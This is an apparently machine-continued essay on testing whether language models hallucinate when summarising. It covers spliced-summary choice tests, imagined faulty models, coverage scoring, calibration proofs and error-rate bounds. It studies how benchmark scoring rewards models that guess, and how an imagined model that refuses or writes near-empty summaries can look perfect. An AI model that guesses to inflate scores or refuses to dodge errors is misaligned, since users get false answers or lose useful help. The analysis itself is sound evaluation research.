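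A correct choice can also overstate a model's ability to detect errors. Even if the model relied on the source, and not on memory or signs of splicing, comparing the two options revealed which fact to check. To claim that a model could have detected a mistake in its own summary, an experimenter needs evidence that it can find the mistake without an alternative to compare.

The same proposal suggests a way to get closer to this. The experimenter trains a model on a small set of human labels for whether an output did what the user wanted, then counts how often the model produces outputs it would itself classify as failures. For summaries, the model could reread each sentence it wrote, with the source but without a corrected version, and say whether the source supports the sentence. Human annotators would have to check its judgements, since a model that rejected everything would appear to recognise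 all its mistakes. An error that the annotators confirm and the model reliably rejects on rereading is much stronger evidence of misalignment in this sense than a correct choice between options A and B.

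## What a model that does not hallucinate should show

A model could score high on a single choice test by copying, by relying on memory, or by noticing where the summaries were spliced. Results from several tests can rule out more of these explanations, because a model that relies on the source should succeed on some tests and lose its advantage on others.

### The predicted results

Suppose the instructions tell the model to use only the source. A model that does not hallucinate should then produce eight results:

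1. It prefers the correct summary to every kind of splice. To reject option B of the library story, a model has to match a date to the right library. To reject C, it has to notice that the source gives no cause, and to reject D it has to leave out something true. An average can hide complete failure on one kind, so the experimenter should score each kind separately.
2. It loses that preference when the experimenter removes the source. With two options and an invented story, accuracy should fall to about 50%, because nothing is left to choose by. With famous events, even a faithful model may pick the true summary if it has to pick something. A high score there is a fault in the test. If the list includes "cannot tell without the document", the model should choose that, whatever it knows.
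3. It changes its choice when the relevant part of the source changes. If "March" and "2029" trade places in the news item, the model should switch from A to B. If "Tuesday" becomes "Wednesday", it should still choose A.
4. It follows the source against its own knowledge. If the source says that the Titanic sank in 1921, the model should choose the summary with 1921, because the task is to report the document. It may add that the ship really sank in 1912, provided that readers can tell this note from the summary.
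5. It rejects true but unsupported additions. Option D should lose to option A under these instructions, though it may win if the instructions ask for helpful background. A model that switches in this way isn't simply choosing the shorter summary.
6. It answers "none" when every option is a splice, and only then, because the best of several unsupported summaries is still unsupported.
7. Its choices survive reordering and paraphrase, since neither changes what the source supports. The paraphrase must not add anything, however. Tam and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a woman falls from Peveril Point. Replacing the name with "a cliff" would make it inconsistent even if Peveril Point is a cliff, because the article doesn't say so. This prediction suits prompted choice best, as unusual wording lowers a likelihood score even when the meaning is the same.
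8. Its own summaries show the same restraint. A model that rejects the flood damage in option C should not invent a cause when it writes. If a user asks why the library is closing, it should answer that the news item gives no reason.

Real models will miss some items, so the experimenter should decide in advance what counts as success. The second prediction needs particular care because it is a prediction of chance performance. With 500 independent pairs, a model that only guesses will usually score between 46% and 54%, and a smaller test could easily fail to detect a modest advantage.

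### Four imagined models

Four imagined models with obvious faults show which of these results do the work.

One model only copies, choosing whichever summary shares the most wording with the source and writing its own by stringing together source sentences. Another answers from memory and ignores the source. A third chooses "none" whenever it can, declines to answer otherwise, and writes "This article is about a library" when asked for a summary. The last always chooses the correct summary but writes poor ones, perhaps because it starts sentences that it cannot finish using the source.

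| Predicted result | Only copies | Answers from memory | Refuses | Chooses well, writes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct summary to every splice | Fails on misleading copied sentences | Passes on famous events | No answer | Passes |
| Loses the preference without the source | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Changes its choice with the source | Passes | Fails | No answer | Passes |
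| Follows the source against its knowledge | Passes | Fails | No answer | Passes |
| Rejects true additions | Passes | Fails | No answer | Passes |
| Answers "none" when all are spliced | Fails | Passes if all are false | Passes | Passes |
| Survives reordering and paraphrase | Fails on paraphrase | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Shows restraint in its own summaries | Mostly passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

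The copying model does surprisingly well. It picks A over B because "library in March" appears in the news item and "library in 2029" does not, and it would follow any change to the source, true or false. The experimenter can expose it by offering a choice between a faithful paraphrase, such as "Mill Road's library is to shut in the spring month of March", and option B, which keeps more of the original wording. The splice about the children's room also exposes it, because every word comes from the source. The preference for copied text in FIB shows that such a model is plausible, at least under likelihood scoring.

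The memory model would get full marks on the first prediction if the test used only famous news stories. It fails when what is true differs from what the source article supports.

The refusing model never gives a wrong answer, so it has a perfect record if the experimenter leaves unanswered items out of the score, as some leaderboards do. If the experimenter instead counts a refusal as a failure whenever a correct option is available, the model fails four of the eight predictions. That rule still wouldn't detect a milder version that chooses correctly and then writes almost nothing.

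Only its own summaries expose the last model. However many choice tests the experimenter adds, they cannot replace checking what a model writes.

### Omission and misleading emphasis

A model could achieve all eight results and still write misleading summaries. "A new library will open in Dunmore in 2029" is faithful to the news item, but a Mill Road resident who reads only that will think the news is good. Similarly, if a medical article reports that a drug shortens colds by a day and damages the liver in one patient in fifty, a summary that gives only the first finding is misleading even though it contains no invented content.

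A summary's emphasis can mislead even when nothing important is missing. A summary could spend two sentences on Councillor Reyes's opposition and mention the vote only in a short clause, making the closure sound undecided.

All eight predictions miss these faults because they concern only whether the source supports a claim. Which supported claims belong in a summary depends on the reader, not just the source. A model could also repeat a dangerous error from the source without comment and still pass, because the note in the fourth prediction is optional.

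### Coverage

An empty summary invents nothing, so an error rate should be reported with a measure of how much relevant content the summary includes. One way to measure this is to list, before any model runs, the facts a good summary should contain, then count how many appear. For the library story there might be five: the council will close the Mill Road library, it will do so in March, Reyes opposed this, a new library will open in Dunmore, and it will open in 2029.

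| Summary | Unsupported claims | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| The council will close a library. | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| The council will close the Mill Road library in March. | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The council will close the Mill Road library in March after flood damage, and a new library will open in Dunmore in 2029. | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| The council will close the Mill Road library in March, though Councillor Reyes opposed this. A new library will open in Dunmore in 2029. | 0 | 5 of 5 |

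The test should score both errors and coverage, because the empty summary ties with the best one if only errors count, and the summary with the invented flood beats option A if only coverage counts. A model can also easily inflate its coverage by copying the whole document, so the test needs a length limit. Choosing the key facts takes judgement, but at least the experimenter does it once, openly, and applies the same list to every model.

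A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how far the answer rate can change the meaning of an error rate. Two models took SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions that a model answers from memory:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

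The last row follows from the other three. o4-mini ranks slightly ahead on correct answers, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Most of the difference in errors comes from gpt-5-thinking-mini answering fewer questions. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered only 48% of them, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, it would have been wrong on about 36% of the total. gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate was ten percentage points lower than that, so it was also better at choosing which questions to answer, or knew more about the ones it chose.

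Owain Evans, in a call for research proposals on truthful and honest AI, defines a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids making false statements. Such a system doesn't have to be knowledgeable, and it can give vague answers or refuse to reveal what it knows. Evans adds that truthful systems will be most useful if they are also knowledgeable and candid, meaning willing to answer as well as they can. A model that refuses to answer is truthful by this definition, but not useful.

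When a source is wrong, a summary can be both faithful and true by attributing the claim to the source, as in "According to the article, the Titanic sank in 1921". Adding the correct date also helps the reader.

### Why a calibrated model makes mistakes

Researchers dispute whether any model could reach an error rate of zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the best-known argument that some models cannot. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

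A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. A model is calibrated if, for each probability, the statements it generates with that probability appear, taken together, as often in real text as in its output. The first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, pushes it towards calibration.

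Suppose that 20% of the statements about lunches in new, truthful text concern lunches that were not in the training data. About 20% of a calibrated model's statements about lunches will also concern lunches that were not in its training data. The model cannot tell which of these lunches happened, and for every true statement about someone's lunch there are a great many plausible false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

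Nobody can observe directly how many true facts are missing from the training data. But a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing share by the fraction of facts that appear exactly once. If many facts turned up only once, many others probably just failed to turn up. In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

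Here n is the number of training documents. With a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002, and the term before it is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about lunches describe something mentioned only once, so a calibrated model would get about half of its statements about lunches wrong. The bound is close to zero for facts that appear repeatedly. The argument does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

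The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the last assumption but don't require the model to be calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. In their setting, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it does innovate, it will hallucinate with high probability. A model that keeps producing new statements is therefore likely to hallucinate even if it isn't calibrated, and more training data alone doesn't remove the problem.

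In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise the earlier argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They connect writing with sorting by using the model's probabilities to classify a mix of texts, half of them valid and half plausible errors chosen at random. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

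The sorting can go wrong in two ways. An error may have a probability above the threshold, in which case the model will tend to generate it. Or a valid text may fall below the threshold. If real text often falls there, a calibrated model must generate texts from below the threshold about as often, and most of the texts there are errors. In both cases bad sorting leads to bad writing:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

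V is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. The factor of two appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the pile. For the birthday of an unknown person, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is very small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

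Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated because real text does not consist mostly of "I don't know". A model that never invents anything may therefore have to give up calibration in this technical sense, though it could still state accurately in words how sure it is.

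*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the opposite view, that hallucination is mathematically inevitable and intrinsic to probabilistic language models. Part of its case is that no list of models, however long, can answer every possible query, and that some problems have no computable solution. This doesn't refute the database example, because a proof that no model can answer every question doesn't rule out a model that avoids hallucinating by declining some of them. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) gives a better reason for doubt, which is that a model that generalises from past cases will sometimes meet new ones where the generalisation fails, just as people do. The model can decline those cases only if it recognises them.

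### Why scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how most tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. For example, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Developers choose between models by their scores, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

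Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and three points sets it at 75%.

The updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This precaution lowered every model's plain accuracy, and GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of one point for errors, the precaution raised every score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below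 zero without the precaution, so never answering would have scored higher.

A choice test with two summaries and no way to abstain has the same flaw in a stronger form, because a guess is right half the time. An experimenter could add a "cannot tell" option and a stated penalty for wrong answers, but a penalty of one point is too low for pairs because a guess earns zero on average, the same as abstaining. With a penalty of three points, a guess loses one point on average. A faithful model should rarely need to abstain when the source is present, so frequent use of "cannot tell" would be a sign of weak reading.

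### When every needed fact is in the prompt

These arguments concern facts that are unavailable to the model, whereas a summariser is given the document. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" for why a model must invent content when it has a source. Anyone who can check drafts against the source can discard the faulty ones.

The proof by Das and Srivastava assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not carry over directly to summarising. If it did, it would count against all summaries, because almost any summary of a new document is absent from the training data, and every useful summariser therefore innovates. In summarising, the source makes some unseen statements more likely than others. A news item that gives March as the closing date supports option A far better than option B, though neither sentence was in the training data.

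Limited memory is another proposed cause of hallucination. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with too little capacity to store a set of random facts will accept many falsehoods as facts, even if the set is finite and the model has seen all of it. This limit also matters less for a summary, because the model can read a fact such as a library's closing date in the document and doesn't need to have stored it. A similar limit might affect how well a model keeps track of a very long document, but the paper's argument doesn't cover that case.

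Errors are still to be expected, because the inequality about sorting and writing also holds for models with prompts, and a model can sort badly even when it has all the information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. They attribute this to models receiving text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Such errors occur when a model is poorly suited to the task, and a better model can remove them. A summariser that merges two sentences badly may have the same sort of problem.

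Training data gives another reason, and the argument from calibration does apply here. A summariser calibrated to XSum's reference summaries would add unsupported details about as often as the journalists did, and the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested came close to that rate. The journalists knew which details were true, whereas the systems had learned how often to add a detail but had no way to determine the right one. The rates may be close partly by luck, but a close match also follows from Kalai and Vempala's reasoning. Better references or further training can fix these errors, because a summariser that has the source does not have to make them.

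Filtering also works only as well as the checker. A checker that accepts a fifth of the faulty drafts will let some reach the reader, and one that is too strict will reject sound summaries and lower coverage.

Current models fabricate answers at rates well above zero. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open models, available around the end of 2025, on questions about supplied documents. The lowest rate of fabricated answers was 1.19%. With 128,000 tokens of text, the lowest rate was 3.19%, and only five of the 26 models tested at that length stayed below 10%. Some models that were good at finding information in the documents still fabricated answers often. These results show that none of the tested models avoided hallucination, but they don't support the paper's claim that it is unavoidable, because other models might avoid it.

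Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every string of words some probability cannot have a hallucination rate of exactly zero, because it could always generate a false string. They add that this matters little if the probability is small. Evans also thinks it too strict to require that a model never make a false statement, since some errors are blameless, such as misunderstanding a newly coined word, and suggests requiring models to correct errors quickly when someone points them out. With summaries, careful readers also disagree about borderline inferences, so below a certain rate an "error" may only be a sentence on which two annotators would differ.

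A hallucination rate too low to matter for a given use is a more sensible target than zero. No theorem rules out such a rate when the source contains everything the summary needs.

### How many correct answers a claim of no hallucination needs

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n independent items right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

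p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 items this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of items.

| Items, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small tests therefore provide very little information about rare errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers about supplied documents. Google's NotebookLM had the lowest rate, with two of 15 answers affected, compared with six of 15 for ChatGPT. Even if NotebookLM had made no errors in its 15 answers, its true error rate could have been as high as 18%.

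In a choice test, the bound also has to allow for lucky guesses. A model that guesses between two summaries is right half the time, so an error rate of up to 1% is compatible with guessing on up to 2% of the items. If the model has to choose correctly with the summaries shown in both orders, two independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time, and the limit falls to about 1.3%.

The items must also be independent. If 300 pairs come from 50 articles, the test may have only about 50 independent results, which raises the upper bound to 5.8%. The bound is also higher for each type of error than for the test as a whole. With 30 items for each of ten kinds of splice, a perfect score puts the overall rate for that mixture below 1%, but the rate for any one kind could be as high as 9.5%.

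The error rate per choice differs from the rate per summary, because a summary usually contains several facts and any of them can be wrong. To make a claim about summaries, the experimenter has to check 300 of them, and the judge's mistakes weaken the result. If a judge that catches 80% of faulty summaries flags none of the 300, the upper bound on the rate of faulty summaries rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

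These bounds apply only to items like those in the test. Choosing the correct date in 300 short news items does not show how a model would handle a merged sentence or a 50-page contract. The labels must also be correct. If three of the 300 items have the wrong summary marked as correct, a model that never errs will score 297, and a model that scores 300 will have chosen the wrong summary three times.
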